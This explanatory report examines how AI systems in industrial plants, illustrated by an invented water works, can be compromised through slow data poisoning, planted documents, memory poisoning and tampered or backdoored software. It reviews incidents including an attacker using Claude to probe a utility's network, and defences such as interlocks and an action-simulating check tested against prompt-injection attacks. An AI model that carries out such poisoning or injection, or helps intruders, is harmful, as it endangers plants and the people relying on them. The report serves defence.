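After most computer failures, engineers restore the last good copy. A slow poisoning attack makes it hard to know which copy is good.

In the holding tank example, an attacker raised the depth that the detector treats as normal from 50 cm to 70 cm over five weekly retrainings. Suppose the works keeps the last four weekly copies of the detector. After the fifth retraining, those copies are set to normal depths of 58, 62, 66 and 70 cm. Restoring even the oldest would leave the normal depth 8 cm too high, and each week the attack goes unnoticed, the works replaces another copy with a worse one.

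A copy of the detector from before the attack would expect the correct 50 cm. But the historian still holds five weeks of false readings as valid measurements. If the engineers restored that copy and retrained it on those weeks in order, it would accept the same small steps and end up expecting 70 cm again. They first have to find and exclude the false readings, which aren't marked in the historian. A separate record, such as an operator's notes from measuring the tank by hand, would help show when the readings went wrong.

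The other two routes have their own ways of coming back.

| Route | Where the compromise is stored | What removes it | What brings it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | False records in the historian, and every model trained on them | Excluding the false records and training a new model from scratch | Retraining on the uncorrected archive, or restoring a model from after the attack began |
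| Altered document store | The planted page, its copies, the search index, and saved summaries or notes | Deleting all of these and rebuilding the index from checked originals | The next import from the same source, an old backup, or a new document that repeats the false advice |
| Tampered software or model file | The installed file, stored copies of it, and any system that stolen keys can open | Installing a version known to be clean and replacing every exposed key at once | An automatic update, a stored copy, a supplier who is still compromised, or a key that the thief still holds |

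Even the planted document, which looks the easiest to remove, can affect the assistant's answers after someone deletes it. Unless the software also updates the index that the assistant searches, the passage with the false five-minute restart time can keep appearing.

Some assistants save notes between conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks in which text from a document enters an agent's saved memory and can influence later sessions. Deleting the document wouldn't delete the note. People can spread the false figure too. If a technician follows the assistant's advice and writes "restarted after five minutes" in a maintenance ticket, the ticket goes into the document store as a genuine record. A later search for the attacker's original text would miss it.

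Replacing a compromised software file may not be enough if the attacker used it to steal passwords. Attackers broke into Trivy a second time after its access keys were not fully replaced, and the works could make the same mistake after removing an infected library. Reinstalling a backdoored model from its original source does not remove the backdoor, because the download contains the same weights.

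### When poison washes out

Routine retraining can also remove poison without anyone knowing it was there. How quickly this happens depends largely on which data the plant uses.

Suppose an attacker falsifies one month of the works' readings and then loses access. If the works trains a new detector each month on the latest 12 months of readings, the false ones drop out after a year. If it trains on every reading since it opened, the false ones stay in the training data, though their share shrinks. One bad month makes up 8% of a one-year archive and 1.7% of a five-year archive. The archive must cover 100 months, more than eight years, before the share falls to 1%, which was enough to do serious damage in the tests by Ozbek and colleagues.

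If a detector updates its old settings at each retraining instead of starting again, its errors shrink gradually. The holding tank's detector moves halfway to the latest accepted readings each time, so if those readings were true, its 20 cm error would shrink to 10 cm, then 5 cm, and to less than 1 cm after five retrainings. However, it would first raise an alert at every true reading. An engineer who took these alerts for false alarms and retrained the detector on all recent readings would unintentionally repair it.

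Changes in the plant also help the defender. A change as large as the one between the two sets of SWaT records would probably make poison fitted to the old behaviour much less effective, although an attack that used a simple trigger, such as a combination of pump states, would be less affected.

In language models, further training on clean data weakened the behaviours planted by Souly and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues, but the harmful command planted by Hu and colleagues still worked afterwards.

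Retraining helps most when the attacker has gone. An attacker who still controls the depth sensor can add new false readings as the old ones drop out of the training data. Retraining the holding tank's simple detector more often would even speed up the attack, because each retraining lets the attacker take another step.

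## Has this happened, and how likely is it?

Almost all the evidence about poisoned models and planted documents comes from researchers who attacked recorded data, public question sets or their own models. Real attacks on industrial plants are common, but published accounts of them contain very little about attacks on a plant's AI.

### What the incident record contains

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) covers 42 groups, campaigns and pieces of malware that researchers described in that quarter. ("APT" means advanced persistent threat, a skilled and patient attacker who often works for a state.) None of the entries describes poisoned training data or altered documents harming an AI system in a working plant. AI appears only as a tool attackers used, mainly to write malware and explore networks.

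Kaspersky, a Russian security company, separately counted 163 incidents that victims confirmed in the same quarter. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) describes five attacks on control systems in detail, and none involved a plant's AI either.

This is one company's account of three months, so it can't rule out cases at other times or cases nobody noticed. Until recently, attackers also had few such systems to target. Products like Diablo Canyon's document assistant and Siemens' code-writing agent are so new that an attack needing a year of preparation might not have happened yet.

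### fast16, a hidden error in engineering software

The closest precedent for a backdoored model is a piece of malware that contains no AI but secretly falsified engineering calculations. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne described it in SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026). The malware's main components date from July and August 2005, at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran.

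fast16 spread between Windows computers that had weak or default administrator passwords, and it avoided computers running certain security products. On an infected computer, it looked for particular engineering programs and altered their instructions as the computer loaded them. One alteration rescaled numbers in the middle of a calculation, so the program ran normally and gave a wrong answer.

Engineers could have caught the error by repeating the calculation on a clean computer. But fast16 was designed to infect the other computers at the same site, so a second calculation there would probably have given the same wrong answer.

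SentinelLABS compared the malware's search patterns with a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and the closest matches were programs for simulating crashes, structures and water movement. In *Fast16*, Symantec confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and concluded that the malware was almost certainly meant to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

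According to Kaspersky's summary of Symantec's work, the malware changed results only when an explosion or compression simulation included a material denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and reaches 30 only under the pressure of an implosion. An engineer who tested the software by simulating a car crash would have seen correct results. When a simulation did include a material above the threshold, the program reported pressures that were too low.

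In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) judges that the malware probably came from the United States and that someone used it against Iran. Kaspersky also thinks the malware's makers used it, because they kept adding support for other versions of the targeted software. How much research it spoiled is unknown.

fast16 shows that a capable attacker was willing to build sabotage that stayed hidden until a chosen condition and then produced wrong numbers for engineers to trust. It is weaker evidence about plants, because it interfered with research calculations and never touched a running process. Its authors also wrote its rules by hand, which gave them much more control over the result than an attacker gets from poisoning training data.

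### Havex and later tampered installers

Havex is the best-known case of malware that reached industrial companies through their suppliers. In 2014, security researchers found that attackers had broken into the websites of three suppliers of industrial equipment and software and added Havex to the installers offered for download. Engineers who ran one of these installers got the malware along with the program they expected. Havex could then search the network for control equipment and send the attackers a list of what it found. It was used for spying and isn't known to have damaged a plant.

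Two similar attacks in April 2026 also reached manufacturers, although neither targeted industrial software. From 8 April, the official website of DAEMON Tools, a disc-image program, distributed installers that contained a backdoor but carried the maker's valid digital signature. Kaspersky saw thousands of attempted infections in more than 100 countries. About 10% of the affected computers belonged to organisations.

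On most of these infected computers, the attackers only collected information about the machine. They put a more capable backdoor on about a dozen, at government, scientific, manufacturing and retail organisations. A company can therefore install tampered software by chance and become a chosen target afterwards.

In the other attack, someone replaced the download links for CPU-Z and related system tools for about 19 hours. Kaspersky identified more than 150 victims. Most were individuals, but some were manufacturers and agricultural businesses.

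Tampered software has the clearest precedents of the three routes into a plant's AI. Sharp7Extend was written to interfere with PLCs, and the LiteLLM attack compromised a component of AI systems, but neither is known to have disrupted a plant.

### The case that attackers have better options

An attacker can often disrupt a plant without attacking the AI. The table shows attacks on control systems described in Kaspersky's two reviews.

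| Target | What the attackers did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli food producer | Changed refrigeration settings and fixed valves open | Destroyed compressors and most of a week of repairs |
| US sites with Rockwell PLCs | Connected over the internet using the maker's own setup software | Stolen project files and false data on operators' screens |
| US petrol stations | Opened tank gauges that had no password | False fuel levels but no physical damage |
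| Water plant in Minot, North Dakota | Put ransomware on the supervisory server | About 16 hours of manual operation |
| Water works in five Polish towns, 2025 | Reached the control systems in some cases | Changed equipment settings |

The attackers who targeted Rockwell PLCs rented computers, installed the program that engineers use to set up the controllers, and connected to PLCs that their owners had left open to the internet. They didn't need a software flaw to do this, and once connected they could immediately show operators false readings. Poisoning the holding tank's detector in the invented example, by contrast, took five weeks and required control of a sensor from the start.

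Poisoning the detector only delays the moment when someone notices an attack. The attacker still has to make the tank overflow or the pump run dry, and one who expects to finish before the operator can react gains little from the delay.

Even with access to the equipment, most attackers don't know how to cause serious damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* makes this argument, using the Israeli food producer as its main example. Sending a command to a valve is easy, but these attackers apparently also knew which valves would let liquid carbon dioxide flow into the compressors, and that the compressors wouldn't survive it. The replacement compressors were of a different type, so the engineers had to rework much of the system.

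The ZionSiphon malware was meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. It appeared on the malware-sharing site VirusTotal on 29 June 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026). Before doing anything harmful, it checked whether the computer was in Israel. A mistake in the code made this check fail everywhere, so the malware deleted itself even on computers in Israel.

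Darktrace, the security company that analysed ZionSiphon, said a working version could have caused significant damage. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives good reasons to doubt this. The malware was designed to add text to settings files on a Windows computer, which in most plants might not change the process at all. Its code for communicating with controllers was incomplete, and its developers had no way to send it new instructions after release. Correcting the one mistake would probably not have made it an effective weapon.

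Still, ZionSiphon may be poor evidence of what attackers know. DomainTools considers it possible that the malware was partly propaganda, meant to frighten people when someone found it. If so, its developers may not have needed it to work.

The sceptical argument is strongest when both the attacker and the plant are ordinary. To plant a harmful line in the water works' pump program through the plant's code-writing assistant, an attacker would need to understand both language models and pumps, and then wait for an engineer to ask for the right program. The same person could instead look for a PLC with no password and try to attack it the same afternoon.

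### The case that the record understates the danger

States sometimes work over much longer periods. OceanLotus, a group that Kaspersky lists among state-style attackers, stayed inside a Vietnamese construction company from November 2024 until February 2026. The makers of fast16 studied nuclear weapons simulations closely enough to falsify only the results they cared about. Such attackers may prefer a slow, hidden method to an obvious one, because operators usually disconnect an exposed PLC after the first attack.

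Hidden attacks are the least likely to appear in a list of incidents. One of fast16's main files had been on VirusTotal for nearly a decade when SentinelLABS described it, and only one of the site's scanning engines flagged it, with limited confidence. A 2015 count of known sabotage of engineering software would not have included it.

The number of public cases can be far lower than the number of attacks. Suppose attackers compromise the AI in ten plants in a year. If each case independently has a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing of none is only about one in 1,000. If each has a 5% chance, the chance of hearing of none is about 60%. The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence that no attacks have happened unless plants are good at finding them, and backdoors are hard to find.

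Investigators of ordinary attacks already have to work with missing evidence. After an attack on Poland's energy sector in December 2025, investigators found that part of it had started from a PLC, which is unusual. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that they had no logs and had to form and test hypotheses. Their first, that someone had left the device open to the internet, was wrong. Investigators of a poisoned model would have even less evidence if the plant hadn't kept old copies of the model and its training data.

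The argument that process knowledge is scarce may also be going out of date. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files from the attack, most of them harmful AI-written scripts.

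The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the industrial equipment and identified it as an important target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in control systems. It then read the maker's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

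OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that its model had analysed and summarised stolen material, and that the company had banned the accounts involved (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

Help Net Security goes further than the evidence when it sees Monterrey as the point where the knowledge gap starts to close. It bases this view on Claude explaining the importance of equipment that the attacker didn't know was there. But recognising an industrial gateway from its login page and manuals is different from knowing which valve will destroy a compressor, and the attack never got far enough to test the second kind of knowledge. Dragos concludes that the models offered no new capability specific to industrial systems. They made known methods faster and the industrial equipment easier to notice.

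In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts targeting Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at US sites, including water and energy companies. The scripts looked like ordinary monitoring tools and could read and change data in a PLC. The agencies think the attackers are studying their targets and testing methods to prepare for later disruption.

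This supports the claim that some attackers prepare patiently and that AI reduces the skill they need. The advisory names no country or group, so it doesn't establish that a state is responsible, and it doesn't describe any damage. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise summarises the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing.

Later tests support the same conclusion. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported that Claude could help plan attacks on PLCs that water utilities use. Kaspersky expects AI tools to supply the knowledge that most attackers lack, partly because industrial companies now bring so many of their technical problems to public models. Kaspersky and Dragos both have a commercial interest in such warnings, although Dragos also cautions against exaggerating what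 AI can do.

### Where the two sides disagree

Sceptics and people who are more worried can both accept every incident described here. Sceptics are mostly talking about the typical attack, which is crude and uses whatever the plant owner has left open, while the others are talking about a few capable attackers whose work might stay hidden for years. A plant owner can have good reason to worry about both ransomware and a poisoned model, even if ransomware is much more likely.

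People disagree about how reassuring the lack of known cases is. It is reassuring if plants would usually notice a compromised AI system, but not if only one case in 20 would become public. No one has measured how often plants notice these compromises or how often cases become public.

They also disagree about what AI will change. It could help an attacker design poisoned data that fits a particular plant, but it already helps attackers find and use exposed PLCs. Both Monterrey and the Siemens campaign involved this simpler kind of attack. Unless AI helps with poisoning more than it helps with those attacks, most attackers will still have no reason to switch. They might switch if plant owners closed the easier ways in.

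For the small water works, the sceptics have the better argument at present. A state is unlikely to spend a year on one town's pump, and a PLC open to the internet would be a more urgent problem than a backdoored model. The argument is weaker for a vendor that supplies hundreds of plants, because one hidden change could reach all of them. The evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate of the likelihood in either case.

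A single well-documented case would do most to change the sceptics' minds, especially if the attacker had poisoned a plant's data or documents despite having an easier way in. A controlled trial could also persuade them if people with no engineering background used AI to cause specific damage in a realistic test plant and similar people without AI failed. The need for process knowledge would then no longer offer much protection.

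Only a search for hidden compromises could provide evidence against the more worried view. Suppose investigators examined the AI systems at 300 randomly chosen plants and found no compromises. If their methods caught every compromise, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of plants were affected. If their methods caught only half, the limit would be about 2%. Investigators would first have to measure their detection rate by planting harmless test backdoors and counting how many they find. Even then, the result wouldn't cover backdoors built to escape those methods.

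## Which defences work in a plant, and what do the rules require?

Testing a model or scanning its weights may not reveal a backdoor, and the water works faces other attacks that are more likely. It therefore gets the best value from defences that also protect it against ordinary break-ins and faults. Some of these keep tampered data, documents and software out of the plant, and others limit what a compromised AI system can do to the pump.

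### What does a signature prove?

A hash is a file's digital fingerprint. The works could hash each month's historian records, keep the hashes where an attacker can't reach them, and use them years later to check that nobody had edited the records. A digital signature also confirms who approved the file, provided nobody has stolen the signing key.

Neither method can show that the file was clean to begin with. Suppose the depth sensor in the holding tank reports 58 cm when the water is at 50 cm. The historian stores 58, the plant hashes the record, and the hash will match as long as the false reading is unchanged. A company can also sign a backdoored model without knowing about the backdoor.

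*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the new version. It also recommends recording every change in an append-only ledger and checking the database's certificate before each training run, which stops if the check fails. These steps should catch someone who edits months of the plant's archive in one batch, but they can't catch someone who falsifies readings at the sensor.

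Ordinary software allows a stronger check. A second party can rebuild some programs from their source code and compare hashes, and a mismatch suggests that someone tampered with the first build. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that this check fails for trained models because small differences in the order and rounding of calculations build up during training. Two untampered runs therefore produce different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

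Suppliers can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of how they trained a model. The plant owner has to trust the supplier's computers, because an attacker who controls them can produce a valid attestation for a poisoned model. The second LiteLLM attack exposed the same weakness in ordinary software when the project's own release process signed the malicious version.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing the work into steps. Preparing the data and converting the finished model to another file format usually give the same result every time, so a second party can repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training then has to be taken on trust. The works' detector is small enough for someone else to retrain it and compare how the two versions behave. This might expose a vendor who had altered the weights, but it would miss false readings in the training data if both versions were trained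 on them.

| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a dataset | Nobody has changed the data since the hash | Whether the readings were true |
| Signature on a model file | The key holder approved this exact file | Whether the model has a backdoor |
| Attestation of training | The supplier vouches for a procedure | Whether an attacker controlled the supplier's computers |
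| Fixed software version | Every installation uses the same release | Whether that release is safe |
| AI bill of materials | Which parts the supplier has listed | Whether any of them is malicious |

### Who can change the records?

Hashes and signatures are more useful if few people can add or change data. At the works, the historian could accept readings only from the control system, and the detector's vendor would need only read access to them. One named person could approve procedures and manuals for the document store. Technicians would still write maintenance tickets, but these could go into a separate collection.

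None of this protects against a false reading from a genuine sensor. NSA and its partners advise watching how the data changes. They consider gradual change more likely to be natural drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. That rule would fail in the holding tank, where the attacker raised the detector's baseline by only 4 cm a week. It could also make a new pump look like an attack if the pump changed the readings overnight.

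Comparing the sensor with an independent measurement is a better test. In the first week of that attack, the sensor reads 58 cm and a measuring stick reads 50 cm. By the fourth week the gap is 20 cm, so even a monthly check would reveal it before the attacker was ready. An attacker who falsified readings only at night could still pass a check made during the day.

The same guidance suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned records. This could help a detector that averages its records, because the false ones would count for less. It is less promising for language models, where extra clean data made little difference in tests by Souly and colleagues.

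Plant owners can also ask suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. A supplier that hadn't noticed a backdoor could honestly sign such a certificate. But the request may reveal which suppliers have checked their data at all.

### Fixed versions and lists of parts

An AI system contains so many packages that their versions should be pinned with software rather than by hand. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that together could form an AI system. The projects listed 4,664 direct dependencies, which had dependencies of their own, bringing the total to 11,508 packages. Third-party packages contained nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves.

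Some parts of an AI system must also match each other, and ordinary installers don't check that they do. The works' document index, for example, is valid only for the search model that created its vectors. If the vendor updates the search model without rebuilding the index, the assistant may retrieve less relevant passages without showing an error. Staff could easily confuse a bad update with an attack.

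A plant owner may be unable to keep a cloud-hosted model at the same version. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. If a provider changes its model and withdraws the old one, customers can restore their own files but not the system they originally tested.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of an AI system's models, datasets and software components, and where each came from. It is most useful after someone discovers a compromise. When the poisoning of LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 became public, a plant owner with a complete list could have searched it for them in minutes. An owner without one would have had to ask each vendor, and some vendors might not have known that their product contained LiteLLM.

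CISA and its partners advise plant owners to request a software bill of materials from OT vendors and to ask where the vendors host their models. They also point to a G7 proposal to add entries describing AI systems to the bill of materials.

Existing lists mostly describe one item at a time, so if a dataset turned out to be poisoned, nobody could reliably use them to find every model trained on it, or later models built from those. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a real case. In December 2023, Stanford researchers identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it, but no software could list all those models. Suppliers also have commercial and legal reasons to keep some of this information secret.

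### Letting data out without letting the AI in

An AI system that only analyses plant data doesn't need a permanent connection into the control network. CISA and its partners recommend that the plant push data out instead. The historian at the works could copy the depth readings to a computer in the office network every minute, and the detector could run there. Where data crosses into a business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer through a staging area that logs the data passing through. With one-way transfer, an attacker who took over the detector would have no route from it to the PLC.

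The attacker could still make the detector stay silent during an overflow. The document assistant's bad advice would also get through, because the operator reads it on a screen and then walks to the pump. The code-writing assistant is a bigger problem, because its program has to go into the PLC to be useful. The works can keep the assistant outside the control network, but the works then depends on the engineer who reviews the program and carries it in.

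One-way transfer doesn't suit a model that helps control a machine in real time. It also doesn't keep the data it sends out confidential. The detector needs only depth readings and pump states, so there is no reason to send the network diagram with them.

### Does network zoning leave little risk?

IEC 62443, a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, calls for dividing a plant's network into zones and allowing only approved communication between them. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues that a company following the standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". The network blocks the AI from communicating outside its zone unless the plant owner has allowed it.

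Several real attacks support Reynolds. A properly zoned control network would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending stolen passwords out. It would also have kept strangers on the internet from reaching the Rockwell PLCs. The article cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The study covered office systems rather than plants, but it suggests that many companies haven't taken even basic precautions.

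However, an attacker can poison a plant's AI using only approved connections. The depth sensor has to send readings to the PLC, the historian has to store them, and someone has to load the pump maker's manuals into the document store. A firewall can check whether the sensor is allowed to send a number, but not whether the tank is really at 58 cm. The sabotage in Sharp7Extend would also have worked inside a zone.

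IEC 62443 covers zones, but also how suppliers should develop and maintain products. A plant owner who followed all of it would have some protection against tampered software. But Reynolds' argument depends on blocking communication, and CISA and its partners note that current international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for IT rather than OT.

If the plant can afford only one of these network or record-keeping measures, zoning is probably the better investment because it blocks the most common attacks. There is little risk that embedded AI will contact an attacker, but a much greater risk that an AI system will give wrong answers over a connection the plant needs.

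### Safeguards that work without the AI

A safety interlock prevents a dangerous action whatever the control software commands. The works could install a float switch in its storage tank and wire it directly to the pump's power supply, so that it cuts the power at 3.6 metres. If a malicious program raised the PLC's limit from 3.5 to 3.9 metres, the switch would still stop the pump. To prevent that, an attacker would have to reach the switch itself.

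Suppose the anomaly detector misses one overflow in ten and the float switch fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail in one overflow out of 1,000. An attacker with a backdoor in the detector can make it miss every overflow, but the switch will still work 99 times in 100. If the switch's signal went through the compromised PLC, however, the same malicious program could disable both.

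Staff can provide a similar check, and the agencies advise training them to verify AI output with other sensors or their own senses. An operator might notice that a pump sounds wrong or its casing is hot even though the screen shows normal readings.

The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Human approval helps only if the person has time and some independent information. An operator who sees only the false advisory will probably agree to restart the pump after five minutes, but would have a reason to refuse if the screen also showed the motor's temperature.

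Finally, the plant needs a way to run without AI. CISA and its partners recommend setting performance limits for an AI system in advance, and returning to ordinary automation or manual control if it falls outside them. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it, so staff would need to practise.

With the AI switched off, the PLC might still be running a program that the code-writing assistant wrote. The works should therefore keep a copy of a program that its engineers wrote or thoroughly checked, and a record of any later changes to the pump or tank.

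### Which measure would stop which attack?

The table applies these measures to the attacks on the water works.

| Attack | What could keep it out | What could limit the harm | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False readings retrain the detector | Checking the depth by hand before retraining | A float switch wired to the pump | The attacker falsifies readings only between checks |
| Someone edits the historian's archive | Few write permissions, and hashes stored elsewhere | The same float switch | The edit happens before the works calculates the hash |
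| The code-writing assistant raises the pump's limit | An engineer's review and a formal check of the limit | The same float switch | The program wears out the pump without overfilling the tank |
| A false restart time enters the document store | Approval and signature checks for new documents | The motor's overheating switch | The false advisory carries the pump maker's real signature |
| A malicious library discards "stop" commands | Approved packages with fixed versions | A stop button wired to the pump | The approved version was already malicious |
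| An assistant sends out the network diagram | No outside connection, and no diagram in its store | Replacing any exposed passwords | A contractor copies the diagram from the screen |

The float switch appears in three rows because it works the same way however the attacker got in. It protects against only one kind of damage, though. A larger plant would need separate interlocks for pressure, temperature and chemical doses, and no interlock can recover stolen information.

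### TwinGridShield: simulating an action first

Some actions are harmful only in conditions too complicated for a float switch to detect. For example, opening a power line may be safe at night but overload neighbouring lines in the afternoon. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a program that simulates each action an AI agent proposes before the grid equipment receives it.

The agent has no direct access to the equipment. It can only propose an action *a*, such as opening a line or changing a generator's output. The program releases the action if it passes two tests:

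$$\text{release } a \iff a \text{ has a valid format and } \hat f(x,a)\in S$$

*x* is the current state of the grid, *f̂* is the simulation that predicts the next state, and *S* is the set of safe states, in which the grid stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limit, and not too many customers lose power. If the action fails either test, the program blocks it, lists the limits the action would break and alerts a person or a separately certified controller. The program doesn't need to detect the attack, because it checks only the action, not the text that led to it.

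Rafy used the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 branches (mostly power lines). The study modelled four ways to mislead the agent: an open instruction to ignore its orders, a disguised instruction, a poisoned procedure from a document store, and a message faked to look as if it came from someone in authority. Half of the 1,000 trials included an attack.

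| Check before release | Unsafe actions released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Valid format only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The text filter caught the attacks that used open instructions or false claims of authority, which contained recognisable phrases. It missed the disguised instructions and the poisoned procedure. Of the attacks tested, the poisoned procedure is the most like the false page in the water works' store. TwinGridShield blocked every unsafe action and no safe ones, and 95% of its checks took 0.44 milliseconds or less.

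The test used a simple program in place of an agent run by a language model. The program was set to choose an unsafe action with a probability of 84% during attacks and 6% otherwise, so the 421 unsafe actions do not measure how easily a real agent would be misled. Rafy also used the same simulation to decide which actions were unsafe and to block them, so the result of zero mainly confirms that the program followed its own rules.

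A more revealing experiment gave the program wrong information about the grid. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that it then released.

| What was wrong | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured demand, too high or too low at random | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Capacity of every branch, lower than the program assumed | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand partly cancelled out, but the capacity errors all made the grid look stronger than it was. An attacker could create the worst case deliberately by raising every capacity in the program's files by a quarter. The records the simulation relies on therefore need hashes and tight write permissions too.

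The water works could build a much simpler version. If the pump raises the water in the storage tank by 0.5 metres an hour and the depth is 3.3 metres, running it for an hour would bring the depth to 3.8 metres, so the program would reject a proposal to do that. But if the sensor falsely reported 2.9 metres, the program would predict 3.4 metres and approve the same proposal.

The study tested single actions on a simplified model that ignores voltage and uses branch capacities Rafy invented. It did not test a series of actions that are individually safe but cause harm together, or a failure that spreads from one line to the next. Rafy still considers network zoning and access controls necessary, because a simulation can't protect confidential information or determine whether an operator's aim is legitimate.

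### What official guidance asks for

The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners focuses on data, while the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers the whole AI system in a plant. The December guidance states that it creates no legal obligations.

Much of its practical value is in what it tells plant owners to demand from vendors before signing a contract. CISA and its partners suggest asking:

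- whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection;
- whether the plant can switch its AI features off;
- how the vendor will store and use plant data;
- whether the vendor will warn customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

The agencies also recommend recording the AI's inputs and outputs and giving it a separate identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. They advise owners to first consider whether an established technology would do the job. For a single tank, a fixed alarm at 3.6 metres may be more useful than an anomaly detector.

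Neither document measures how well its recommendations work together or identifies which ones a small plant should adopt first. The data guidance recommends certified storage devices and digital signatures that resist attacks by quantum computers. A plant with one engineer is unlikely to manage these alone, so its owner would probably have to get most of this protection through the vendor's contract.

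### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest technical requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. The article also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence what it learns later.

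These requirements don't yet apply to plants. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date for AI in critical infrastructure as 2 December 2027. The dates don't depend on when the standards are finished, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension.

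The Act covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the amended definition, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. The regulation's introduction says systems meant only to assist users, automate tasks or improve performance don't have a safety function.

A detector sold to prevent overflows would probably count. The document assistant and the code-writing assistant might not, although either could lead someone to damage the pump. Their makers could argue that these assistants only help users, while a regulator might reply that people can be endangered when the assistants fail.

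A vendor that puts a detector on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers a wider range of products. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, it applies to hardware and software on the EU market that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this duty covers products already on the market, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them. This is relevant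 to plants because they often keep using equipment after its support ends.

National security teams share the reports with each other, but the European Commission says a team may delay sharing them in exceptional cases for security reasons.

| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure |
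| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials. It must cover at least the direct dependencies, so a list for the works' document assistant could include the agent framework but leave out the gateway library that the framework installs. Manufacturers don't have to give the list to customers. A plant owner who wants a full list will still have to require one in the contract.

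If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, the European Union treats it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too. This applies only to the AI Act requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers.

### Binding rules in the United States

The closest US rules are the mandatory standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets for the high-voltage grid. Since October 2020, its supply-chain standard, CIP-013, has required companies to plan for security risks when they buy equipment, software and services for their more important control systems. The plans must cover how vendors report security incidents and connect remotely, and how the company checks that software is genuine and unaltered.

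A related standard, CIP-010, requires companies to verify the source and integrity of certain software before installing it, if the supplier provides a way to do so. A signature check like this would miss a backdoor that was already in the file when the vendor signed it. In September 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, ordered it to strengthen the rules on identifying, assessing and responding to supply-chain risks.

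NERC's standards were written for control systems in general and contain no specific test for poisoned training data or altered document stores. They also don't apply to water works. If the invented works were in the United States, its owner could voluntarily adopt the measures in the federal AI guidance.
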